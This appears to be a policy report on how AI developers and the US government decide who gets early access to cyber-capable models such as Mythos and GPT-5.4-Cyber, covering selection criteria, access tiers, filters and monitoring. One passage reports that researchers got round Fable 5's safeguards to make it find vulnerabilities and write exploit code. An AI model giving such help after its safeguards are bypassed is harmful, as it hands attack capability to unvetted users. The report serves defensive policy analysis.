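| Authorisation for researchers | Functions blocked for the public, such as writing exploits, behind identity checks and logging | Many vetted researchers | Manage access |
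| Rapid response force | A model for finding and fixing flaws before products ship | A small, trusted group of keystone defenders | Manage access |
| Attack testing as a service | Simulated attacks at the level of a nation state and warnings about flaws, but not the model | Keystone defenders and critical infrastructure | Deny by default |

Two of these closely resemble programmes that companies later built. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that they had named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members of their rapid response force, and all three became Glasswing partners. OpenAI's Trusted Access closely resembles the scheme for researchers. Testing as a service has no full equivalent among the main programmes, perhaps because the developer would have to pay for the work up front and the customer would have to let outsiders attack its most sensitive systems.

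### Invitation or published criteria

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first recipients itself. Its eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic explained that the partners' foundational systems represent "a very large portion of the world’s shared cyberattack surface", and that it still needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Its argument is mainly about the reach of the partners' systems, and keeping the group small makes up for the missing safeguards.

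When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it gave more weight to the harm an attack could do. It said its partners all had a codebase on which a successful attack "could be catastrophic", and many of the new ones were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. It planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. But it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools of this kind, which is too many for any company to invite one at a time.

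OpenAI initially proposed to choose recipients using clear, objective, published criteria and identity checks, to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn’t". By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. TechInformed reported that, in its action plan that month, the company rejected both unrestricted release and access limited to a small group of selected organisations, arguing that attackers were already using AI. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

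The two companies disagreed somewhat less than this suggests, because they were giving out different things. Mythos Preview was a new model that the public didn't have, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of an existing one, so OpenAI would have given away less by choosing a bad recipient. OpenAI still began with a limited rollout to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Help Net Security.

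Invitation is quick and lets the developer choose a group that together covers the most important software, but outsiders cannot check the choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft received Mythos Preview and also sold access to it through their clouds. They would have qualified on reach anyway, but a smaller cloud company cannot tell whether its lack of a business relationship with Anthropic counted against it. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June. CyberScoop's sources said the new recipients included Netskope and Rubrik, which sell cloud security and data management. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

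Published criteria let applicants see what they lack and challenge a refusal. But an identity check gives only weak evidence of what an applicant intends, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks won't prevent all misuse. Objective criteria also tend to favour applicants who can document their competence. For its middle tier, Anthropic accepts evidence such as a security certificate, a testing accreditation or a bounty programme that has run for a year, and a small but competent team may have none of these.

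Criteria of this kind determine who qualifies for access, but OpenAI still uses judgement to decide who gets it first. One factor it weighs is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which no identity check can measure. By November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes had largely converged. Anthropic had published criteria for its tiers in October, and OpenAI required organisations already admitted to Daybreak Red to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

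Early invitations can have lasting effects. Help Net Security reported that Glasswing members would move into Anthropic's top tier without new approval for the models they already used, while a new applicant has to explain what it can't do in the tier below. Some members would surely meet that requirement, but a browser maker or a bank may not need a tier that allows attacks on power grids. A developer could avoid giving early members this lasting exemption by having its first invitations expire and asking everyone to apply under the published rules afterwards.

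### Six applicants for three places

Suppose a developer has enough staff to check and support three new recipients this month, and six apply. The first is a browser maker with a large security team. The second is a pair of volunteers who maintain a library that other companies build into their products. The third is a regional hospital that runs software made by others. The fourth is a security provider that looks after 500 small firms, which all use the same tools, so one fix protects them all. The fifth is a bounty hunter who reports flaws in products with about 40 million users each. The sixth is a telecoms operator based abroad with 20 million subscribers.

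The figures below are invented. "Harm" is the relative damage to one person if an attacker exploits a flaw, and "fixes" is the number of serious flaws fixed during the head start. The score is people times harm times extra fixes.

| Applicant | People protected by each fix (millions) | Harm | Fixes without the model | Fixes with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 500 | 1 | 150 | 200 | 25,000 |
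| Telecoms operator | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Two-person library | 800 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3,200 |
| Bounty hunter | 40 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 400 |
| Security provider | 1 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Regional hospital | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

On this score, the browser maker, the telecoms operator and the library get the places. A developer that used only one criterion would choose differently. For security and conduct, the next table is based on the assumptions that larger organisations protect their accounts better, and that the hunter, the browser maker and the library have the longest public records of handling vulnerabilities well.

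| Criterion used alone | Who gets the three places |
|---|---|
| People protected by each fix | Library, browser maker, bounty hunter |
| Harm per person | Hospital, telecoms operator, security provider |
| Total fixes with the model | Browser maker, security provider, telecoms operator |
| Keeping access secure | Browser maker, telecoms operator, security provider |
| Record of conduct | Bounty hunter, browser maker, library |
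| Fewest fixes without the model | Library, bounty hunter, hospital |

Every applicant gets a place under at least two of the six criteria, but none gets one under all six. A developer that chose its criterion after reading the applications could therefore justify almost any list, which is a good reason to publish the criteria and their weights beforehand.

The combined score is more stable, but it still depends on guesses. The hospital would need a harm figure more than 100 times higher to win the third place, so no reasonable adjustment gets it in. The telecoms operator, however, could lose its place to the bounty hunter. If the law in its home country requires it to tell the government about unfixed flaws, it may fail the minimum standard for conduct, however honest its staff are.

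### When to scan instead

The library gains little from having the model because its two volunteers have only a few hours a week, and the model would find far more flaws than they could repair. Suppose the developer's engineers scan the library's public code, check the results and send tested patches, which the volunteers only have to review. If the volunteers can then fix 20 flaws rather than five, the library's score rises from 3,200 to 15,200. The library no longer needs its place, which goes to the bounty hunter, and the total for all the applicants served rises from 32,200 to 44,600. Even if the scanning used up all the staff time that the third place would have needed, the total would be 44,200.

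Scanning on an applicant's behalf works best when the developer can get the code, understand it without much help and do some of the repairs. It especially suits an applicant that couldn't protect its access. It would be a poor choice for the browser maker, which has many more engineers who know the code better. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how much recipients can add. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 flaws between April and October, while Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 between April and July. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and they searched different code, but Anthropic could hardly have done all that work itself.

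Scanning code wouldn't help the hospital much either, since it owns so little code. It would benefit more as a customer of the security provider. A provider that looked after 100 such hospitals and achieved the same two extra fixes at each would score 3,000, nearly as much as the library did with the model. This is why OpenAI proposed in its April plan to reach small operators through managed security providers, and why Anthropic has been working with vendors to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

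However, an attacker who compromises one of these intermediaries could reach all of its customers, because a provider has to be able to log in to their networks. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote management tools accounted for 26% of the threats detected on customers' machines. An allocator should therefore require a higher minimum standard of security from a provider than from any one of its customers.

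The actual programmes would treat the six rather differently from the score. ETV Bharat (2026) lists regional hospitals among those that can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, so our hospital could get direct access. The bounty hunter can apply for that tier too, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the tiers meant for developing exploits. The provider needs separate approval from Anthropic to use its access for customers. OpenAI doesn't let providers use Daybreak access for customers and refers them to its partner programme, whose members include Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

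### Lotteries, auctions and queues

A developer could also choose recipients by lottery instead of ranking them. A lottery is hard to influence by lobbying and treats equal applicants equally. It would also let researchers compare winners with losers to see how much access helps, which is difficult when the developer picks the most promising applicants. But drawing three of the six names at random would leave out the browser maker half the time and give an average score of 16,360, about half that of the best three. Lotteries make more sense for a group of similar applicants, such as 200 maintainers of small libraries competing for 20 places.

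An auction would raise money and partly reveal who expects to use the model most, but applicants bid according to their own losses and budgets. The library's volunteers could offer almost nothing, although 800 million people would benefit from their work, while a ransomware gang behind a respectable front company might bid a lot. OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Prices are a reasonable way to ration computing time among recipients who have already passed the checks, as long as credits cover those who can't pay.

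A first-come queue is easy to run and understand, but it favours organisations with staff who watch for announcements. The hospital would probably hear about the programme last. Some queueing is unavoidable wherever people review applications, and Anthropic makes waiting less of a problem by giving applicants for its higher tiers access to any lower tier they qualify for in the meantime. A developer could also review the most valuable applications first and use the date of arrival only to break ties.

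### Who has to wait

The most common complaint about the first Glasswing group was that large American companies got access first, and all eleven of the outside launch partners are based in the United States. The reply is that these companies have customers in other countries, so a fix to Windows or the iPhone protects people in Kenya as well as in California. That answers the complaint for shared software, but not for systems that only one country uses, such as its telephone network or tax system.

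Anthropic's June expansion partly corrected this. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that it included communications operators, among others. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, which the Financial Times got from one unnamed source. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, so our telecoms operator's chances would have depended heavily on its country.

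Recipients' commercial rivals also have a grievance. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure. If CrowdStrike has the model and a smaller rival doesn't, the rival's customers may switch to CrowdStrike for reasons unrelated to the quality of either company's work. A developer can limit the damage by admitting comparable vendors at the same time.

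The developer can also let recipients share what they learn. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had relaxed a rule that kept findings inside the programme, and that large American banks had shared their findings with community and regional banks. This helps when both banks run the same software, but the smaller bank still can't use the model to search its own systems.

Small maintainers have had to wait for access to the model, but they have received other help. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers apply for access through a separate programme. In August, it set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI had scanned over 1,000 projects for free by April, and through its Patch the Planet initiative it works with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source code. For a project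 like our two-person library, such help may well be more useful than access to the model.

Independent researchers have a better case for early access, because nobody can do their work for them. They look for flaws that a product's maker has missed, so a scan that only the maker can order doesn't help them. Developers object that individuals are numerous and hard to supervise, and that stolen or misused accounts are a danger. These concerns justify closer monitoring more than exclusion. The 2025 report suggests letting researchers work in a sealed environment that the developer controls. This would allow a researcher with a long record to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, without being able to take the exploit out of the environment. OpenAI has already allowed some individuals into Daybreak Red as exceptions, though it doesn't explain on what grounds.

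In Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that it was sensible to start with the largest vendors, since the model is best at the kind of code they write. But he worries about unusual software in fields such as industrial controls, where an attacker could supply the expertise that the model lacks. He therefore wants developers to give early access to academic researchers and specialists in these fields, with funding for those who need it.

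He offers no measurements, and his argument depends on how much a specialist adds to the model. The five infrastructure attacks in the 2025 report are some evidence against it, because the attackers mostly got in through bad settings and had little need for flaws in obscure equipment. But those attacks date from 2015 to 2021. Attackers may have ignored such flaws because they were hard to find, and models are making them easier to find. Ee and Kraprayoon make a similar point about hospitals, utilities and ports, which have relied on skilled attackers being too few to bother with them.

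Adding power and water companies in June didn't fully meet Schneier's objection. An operator usually can't change the code in its controllers and may not employ anyone who understands it. The equipment's maker does employ such people, so makers of industrial and medical devices are probably better candidates than the plants and clinics that buy from them. Having the AI developer scan the code itself is less promising here than for an open-source library, because the developer has neither the code nor the expertise. If a maker lacks security staff, the AI developer could pair the maker's engineers with an experienced security researcher and have them work on a replica of the equipment. UPGRADE, an American government programme for hospitals, is spending more than $40 million on tools for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and one of its teams is building replicas of whole hospital systems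 for testing.

Before setting places aside, a developer could also test how far Schneier is right by running the model on the same controller twice, once alone and once with a control engineer directing it, and comparing the flaws found. If the engineer makes little difference, the big vendors can reasonably keep their priority. If the engineer doubles the number of flaws found, the field needs places of its own.

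## Who should decide

The developer usually makes the first decisions about access, but a government or an industry or standards body could make later ones. The US government began to decide some cases during 2026.

### Three candidates

The developer knows the model best, because it has test results that nobody else has seen, and it can act fastest, because it carries out its own decisions. But it may know very little about the software a gas network depends on, and the public can't remove its reviewers if they choose badly. It also has products to sell, so the companies it turns down will suspect its motives even when it decides honestly.

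A government may know from its intelligence on attackers that an applicant that looks respectable is a front for a foreign spy agency, which an identity check might never reveal. It can warn every developer about the same applicant, and in a democracy it answers to voters and courts. The main objection to letting a government decide is that some of the agencies with the most hacking expertise also carry out attacks. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency with a stock of zero-days would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could use them before anyone patched them. He also expects the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes with other countries.

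An industry or standards body could write one set of criteria for every developer and draw on engineers from many companies, as FIRST did for flaws that affect many products. But it couldn't force a developer to comply, and its most active members would probably be large companies that already have access. Its members would also need time to agree, and the head start may last only a few months. It therefore seems better suited to writing rules between releases than to judging applicants during a release.

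### The argument for public rules

"Responsible Advanced Access", which Aspen Digital published in 2026, argues against leaving the choice to individual developers. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone with access to a model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits at scale has a powerful new cyber tool.
2. Developers alone decide who gets advanced access.
3. One model may find flaws in operating systems, network equipment and open-source code that everyone relies on. The choice of recipients therefore affects the public, even if the law leaves it to the developer.
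4. When each company chooses privately and case by case, the public faces three risks: gaps in security coverage, distorted markets, and speed without coordination.
5. Vulnerability disclosure once had similar problems, and public rules made security work faster.

The paper concludes that a public debate among the affected parties should produce the rules.

The coverage risk arises because no single company can see all the technology that critical infrastructure uses. Phone networks, power grids and banks run on different equipment, so a developer may miss a whole sector. Anthropic's first list had no power or water companies, which is some evidence for this. The market risk is that customers may leave a company that didn't get access, while the company can only guess whether it was left out because of risk, relevance or relationships. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured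 it. The last risk is that developers release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them. Users of the Mythos models have found flaws much faster than anyone has patched them, though public rules wouldn't have supplied the engineers needed to patch them.

The second step went out of date in June 2026, when the US government began approving customers. A government that chooses secretly and case by case creates the same three risks as a company that does. The problem is mostly the secrecy and improvisation, so a developer can solve a good part of it by publishing its criteria and following them.

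The fifth step is probably the weakest. Disclosure customs took decades to develop, but a model may lose its lead before a public debate about it is over.

Aspen Digital wants a public framework to answer five questions, and offers partial answers:

| Question | Proposed answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would endanger security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings | How to rank them when too many qualify |
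| What must participants do? | Handle access securely, test methodically, share lessons promptly and coordinate with peers | Who checks that they do |
| How does access expand? | In phases, so that repairs begin before the capability spreads | What ends each phase |
| Who convenes the parties? | An existing body, such as a US telecommunications advisory committee, a council for one industry, or a group led by the US standards institute NIST | Which of them has the last word, and how other countries take part |
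| Who defines the rules? | The rules should cover permitted use, misuse, enforcement and penalties | Who writes them |

The answer to the last question describes what the rules contain but doesn't identify who should write them. The proposal is therefore much stronger on how to decide than on who should make the decisions.

All four of its authors work for Comcast, an American cable and internet company. Comcast would probably qualify under the proposed criteria, and Glasswing's launch partners included no telecoms operator. Two of the four have held posts in organisations that the paper suggests as conveners. Aspen Digital lists these affiliations with the paper. The affiliations don't make the argument wrong, since a water company could make nearly the same one, but they are a reason to consult other sectors, and organisations too small to employ policy staff, before adopting the criteria.

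The paper also discusses who should pay. Faster discovery gives infrastructure operators more to repair at once, and developers have to pay for extra oversight. It argues that this work serves the public and that governments will probably need to help fund it, as they have sometimes funded repairs after disclosures.

### BSA's position and the developers' replies

BSA's *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* is more favourable to the existing programmes. BSA, an association of software companies, praises Glasswing and Trusted Access and wants governments and industry to build a single voluntary process that gives defenders access first. The process would have defined roles and criteria, be open about how decisions are made, and be coordinated between countries. It would sensibly apply only to models that enable substantially more sophisticated attacks than other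 available models do. BSA also wants the "most capable and impactful" defenders served first, which will often mean large software companies like those it represents.

Developers can reply that they have already done much of this, since both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish entry criteria. They can add that very detailed criteria would help a front company prepare a convincing application, and that a negotiated process would be too slow. They can also argue that competition limits bad decisions, because a defender that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. That is true only while the two have comparable models and the same officials don't approve customers for both. The argument about speed is the strongest, but it supports letting the developer decide first more than it supports leaving that decision unreviewed.

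### What the US government has done

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

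A 30-day wait for review uses up much of a short head start. If attackers need seven months to catch up and each fix takes 120 days, the wait leaves other defenders 64 days instead of 94 to find flaws that can still be fixed in time. The review would delay them less if it took place while the developer was still finishing the model.

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export control, to restrict access to an Anthropic model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small group of Glasswing partners, with fewer. On 12 June it received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both versions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent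 the directive. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5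 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both returned the next day.

This is mostly Anthropic's account, and the government may have known something it left out of the letter. But if the company's tests are right, the directive removed a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. The reported bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to partners with fewer safeguards. Those defenders lost the model for at least two weeks.

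Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is would help, and Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A government could announce in advance the score at which it would step in.

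OpenAI received a request rather than a directive. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that officials wanted GPT-5.6 released only to government-approved partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the approvals were happening "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* quoted an objection from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, "No law. No process. No oversight." It also put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named.

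In July the administration launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for government and companies to find and fix vulnerabilities together. An unnamed source in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) claimed that it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts may be partly true. A company can legally refuse a government request, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply because its request came two weeks after another part of the government had forced its main rival to switch off two products.

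Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the rules. The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said selected technology companies got a preview, while most smaller and open-source developers did not. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it still had not done so in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Meanwhile, companies wanted to become "trusted partners" but didn't know how, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

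By October, Anthropic was reviewing every new applicant for its top tier in depth with the US government. The US government has now blocked access by order, delayed it by request, and helped choose recipients. There is no public sign that any government has ordered a developer to admit a particular defender.

### Allies and other countries

The June directive restricted access by nationality, so it treated a British hospital's security team the same as a foreign spy. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. With such checks, a developer could have kept serving its American customers, but its foreign partners would still have lost access.

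Even government testers in allied countries have had trouble getting access. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House made the request in September because it wanted to secure American systems before developers shared new models with partners. The request affected Britain's AISI, which has supplied much of the independent evidence about what restricted models can do. The administration dropped it within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Unlike a defender, an evaluation institute needs a model to measure how dangerous it is, so that others can decide who should get access. Without the institute's tests, they have to rely on the developer's own figures.

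Other allied bodies, including NATO and ENISA, have reportedly had more success getting access. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible for its top tier. It also considers the laws where an applicant operates and whether anyone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is fair to ask this about a company in any country, including the United States.

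Leicht suggests that allies bargain for access. A country would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of the newest models. If the companies broke the promise, the country could cut the power to their data centres. If Washington tried to restrict access, companies that had invested abroad would complain. Events in June, a month after he made the proposal, showed that such a guarantee might fall short. Anthropic had to comply with the directive immediately, and a contract with a foreign government would not have changed that. The bargain might still discourage long restrictions, but it would do little in the first weeks, which matter most for a head start. Countries with no spare energy or money to offer would get nothing from it.

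For systems that only such a country uses, the easiest remedy may be to give access to one trusted national team, which could search for vulnerabilities on behalf of local hospitals and utilities. CERT Polska's work on MikroTik routers is an encouraging precedent. The developer would have to vet one foreign recipient rather than hundreds, though a government with a record of spying on its critics would be a poor choice.

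### When the allocator is also a competitor

Anthropic sells models to security companies, and its own scanning product, Claude Security, competes with theirs. Safety rules like those of its Cyber Verification Program can therefore also give it a commercial advantage. A security company admitted to the programme can use the model on its own code. It can also apply to use the model on customers' systems, provided that its own staff run the model and customers receive only finished reports or patches. But as of October, a company that wanted to sell a scanner for customers to operate themselves could only register its interest, because Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for such products.

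There is good reason for caution, because a product that passed customers' instructions straight to the model would give its capabilities to people nobody had checked. This reason is weaker when customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, since Anthropic relies on similar limits to justify offering Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Anthropic hasn't kept the market to itself, as it has been working with some vendors to build Mythos 5 into their products. But other vendors have to wait while Anthropic sells Claude Security.

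The bias could also run the other way. Google resells Anthropic's models and sells competing ones. A developer might refuse such a company to protect its lead, or admit it too readily to protect its sales. Keeping sales staff out of the reviews would help with both problems. A developer could also let outside vendors use a model for a given purpose from the day its own product does, and send applications from direct competitors to an outside reviewer.

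Governments have a similar conflict. The NSA decides which models the executive order covers, and it may be among the first to use them. The order restricts how the government can use its early access. These restrictions could include a duty to report any flaws it finds to the makers, but outsiders cannot check whether they include this duty while the framework remains secret. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would let the government keep some of those flaws secret.

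### Making decisions accountable

The developer, the government and a body independent of both should share control. The developer is best placed to make the first decision, the government to spot hidden ties to attackers, and the independent body to write the criteria and hear complaints. But when control is shared, each party can blame another. In June OpenAI said that the administration approved its customers, and in July the White House said that companies made the decisions. An applicant turned down under those conditions wouldn't know whom to ask, so every refusal should name the party that made it.

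Developers have made the most progress on publishing criteria. Anthropic lists the reasons it may reject an organisation: the nature of the organisation's work, doubts about its identity, the laws and risks where it operates, the customers it serves, and the tier it wants. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. Applicants can't tell how much each reason counts, but they know considerably more about these reasons than about the criteria the government applies in its part of the top-tier review.

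Deciding how much to tell rejected applicants is harder. A real hospital that learns it failed on login security can fix the problem and reapply, but a front company that learns which false document exposed it can forge a better one. A developer could tell every applicant which criterion it failed and how to meet it, and withhold the evidence only when it suspects deception. An outside reviewer should see that evidence, because otherwise the developer could justify any refusal by claiming to suspect deception.

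Anthropic's rules let it narrow or withdraw access but describe no appeal. The White House order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an applicant couldn't rely on it in court. Appeals should be decided quickly by someone who took no part in the first decision. If the first review and the appeal each take 30 days, a successful applicant loses half of a four-month head start. A decision within a week, even a provisional one that grants a lower tier of access, would be more useful than a thorough one two months later.

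Outside audits are becoming common for safety but not for access. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to having external auditors and board committees check their safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of the month. In November, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would work inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their assignments cover the behaviour of its models and the quality of its monitoring, but not who gets access.

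An auditor could test whether a developer favours its own customers when it grants access. Suppose the developer approves 60 of 100 applicants who are already customers and 30 of 100 who aren't. The gap might reflect favouritism, or customers might have better security or more complete paperwork. The auditor could remove names and sales records from a sample of the applications and have new reviewers assess them. If the new reviewers approved both groups at about the same rate, the first reviewers had probably favoured customers. If the gap remained, the criteria might explain it, and the auditor could check whether they measure security or just the ability to fill in forms.

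## Setting the terms of access

Once a defender is admitted, the developer still has to decide what the defender may do with the model and how to detect problems. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which took its three-tier form in October 2026, is a good example because its detailed terms are public. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring and get Claude without its filters. This is roughly accurate for professional attack testers, but ordinary defenders accept the monitoring and still have many of the filters.

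### Identity, attestations and evidence

An individual applicant must show a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on everyone's behalf. Anthropic ties approval to the account that applied, so a company with two accounts needs two approvals. All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

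These measures give Anthropic someone to hold responsible afterwards and make it harder for anyone it has removed to return under another name, but they don't reveal what an applicant intends.

An organisation must then attest that it has certain security controls, and the list grows with the tier:

- For Defense Access, the lowest tier, it needs multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with something more than a password. From 15 December 2026 the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and the organisation's programs may no longer use long-lived API keys. Until then, it was enough to replace the keys every seven days.
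- For Red Team Access, staff must also use company accounts on devices the organisation controls, with limits on outbound network connections, and they must have passed background checks.
- For Specialized Access, the organisation also needs single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

An attestation is the applicant's own word. Anthropic can enforce some of what applicants attest to, because its console keeps a workspace (a separate area within a customer's account) inactive until the settings meet the requirements. It can't easily check whether a company ran background checks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends assessing an outsider's security before granting access rather than relying on promises. Assessing thousands of applicants would be expensive, so a developer could reasonably inspect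 a random sample, plus everyone in the top tier.

Red Team applicants must also show that they do this work professionally. A testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as full membership of FIRST, a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify if it has been registered for a year, describes its testing services in public, employs at least two certified testers and can produce a recent client reference or redacted report. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up at the source, such as an entry in a public register, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough.

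The route for smaller firms partly addresses the complaint that published criteria favour applicants with paperwork. It is also easier for a front company to exploit, because it relies more on documents the applicant supplies.

### What each tier allows

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
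| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same models, and Anthropic adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so its blocks on dangerous biology, for example, stay in place. In every tier, it prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Most attackers won't state their purpose, but the last prohibition gives Anthropic clear grounds for removing those who do. Help Net Security reports that real-time filters in Red Team Access still block actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

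Anthropic keeps Specialized Access, its top tier, for teams that attack critical infrastructure with permission, and expects most operators of that infrastructure to use Defense Access. Running a power station therefore doesn't qualify a company for the top tier. An applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list what it can't do in the tier below. This keeps the top tier small, and it is fairer than admitting companies by their importance, because an operator may be vital to a country and have no use for a model that attacks turbines.

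### From submission to first use

If Anthropic meets its targets, a firm of 12 penetration testers that wants to use the model on its clients' networks gets Defense Access after two days and Red Team Access after two weeks. Neither covers work for clients, so the firm must also register its service separately and name a company officer who signs off on it. That review takes about another week. If the firm applies for each approval in turn, it starts its first client job after three weeks, which is about a sixth of a four-month head start. Firms that use the models through a cloud provider wait roughly five more business days for Mythos.

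Anthropic has sped up its responses for the bottom tier, Defense Access. In October it aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and by December the target for Defense Access was two. Red Team Access, the tier that exploit writers need, takes weeks, and Specialized Access takes even longer.

On most products, an administrator has to assign the tier to a workspace or role after approval before anyone can use it. Anthropic advises treating the tier like any other privileged access. In the two upper tiers, the firm may add only people from the team named in its application. In Anthropic's console, every administrator of the account counts towards the limit, and a firm that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it complies again. That is a harsh penalty for an administrative slip, but it gives the firm a strong reason to remove people who have left.

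If Anthropic rejects an application, the applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic admitted in its earlier, single-tier rules that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and reapplying works well if the problem was a broken link or a missing certificate. It helps little with some of the other stated grounds for refusal, because a company can't quickly change the laws of the country it operates in, and one refused for mainly serving police forces would have to find other customers.

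### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also separates ordinary defenders from those who write exploits, but the difference between its tiers lies partly in the models themselves.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for most defenders | Defense Access: the main models with some cyber filters loosened | Daybreak Blue: general models without the system-level filters |
| Tier for developing exploits | Red Team Access: the same models with fewer filters | Daybreak Red: models trained for security work |
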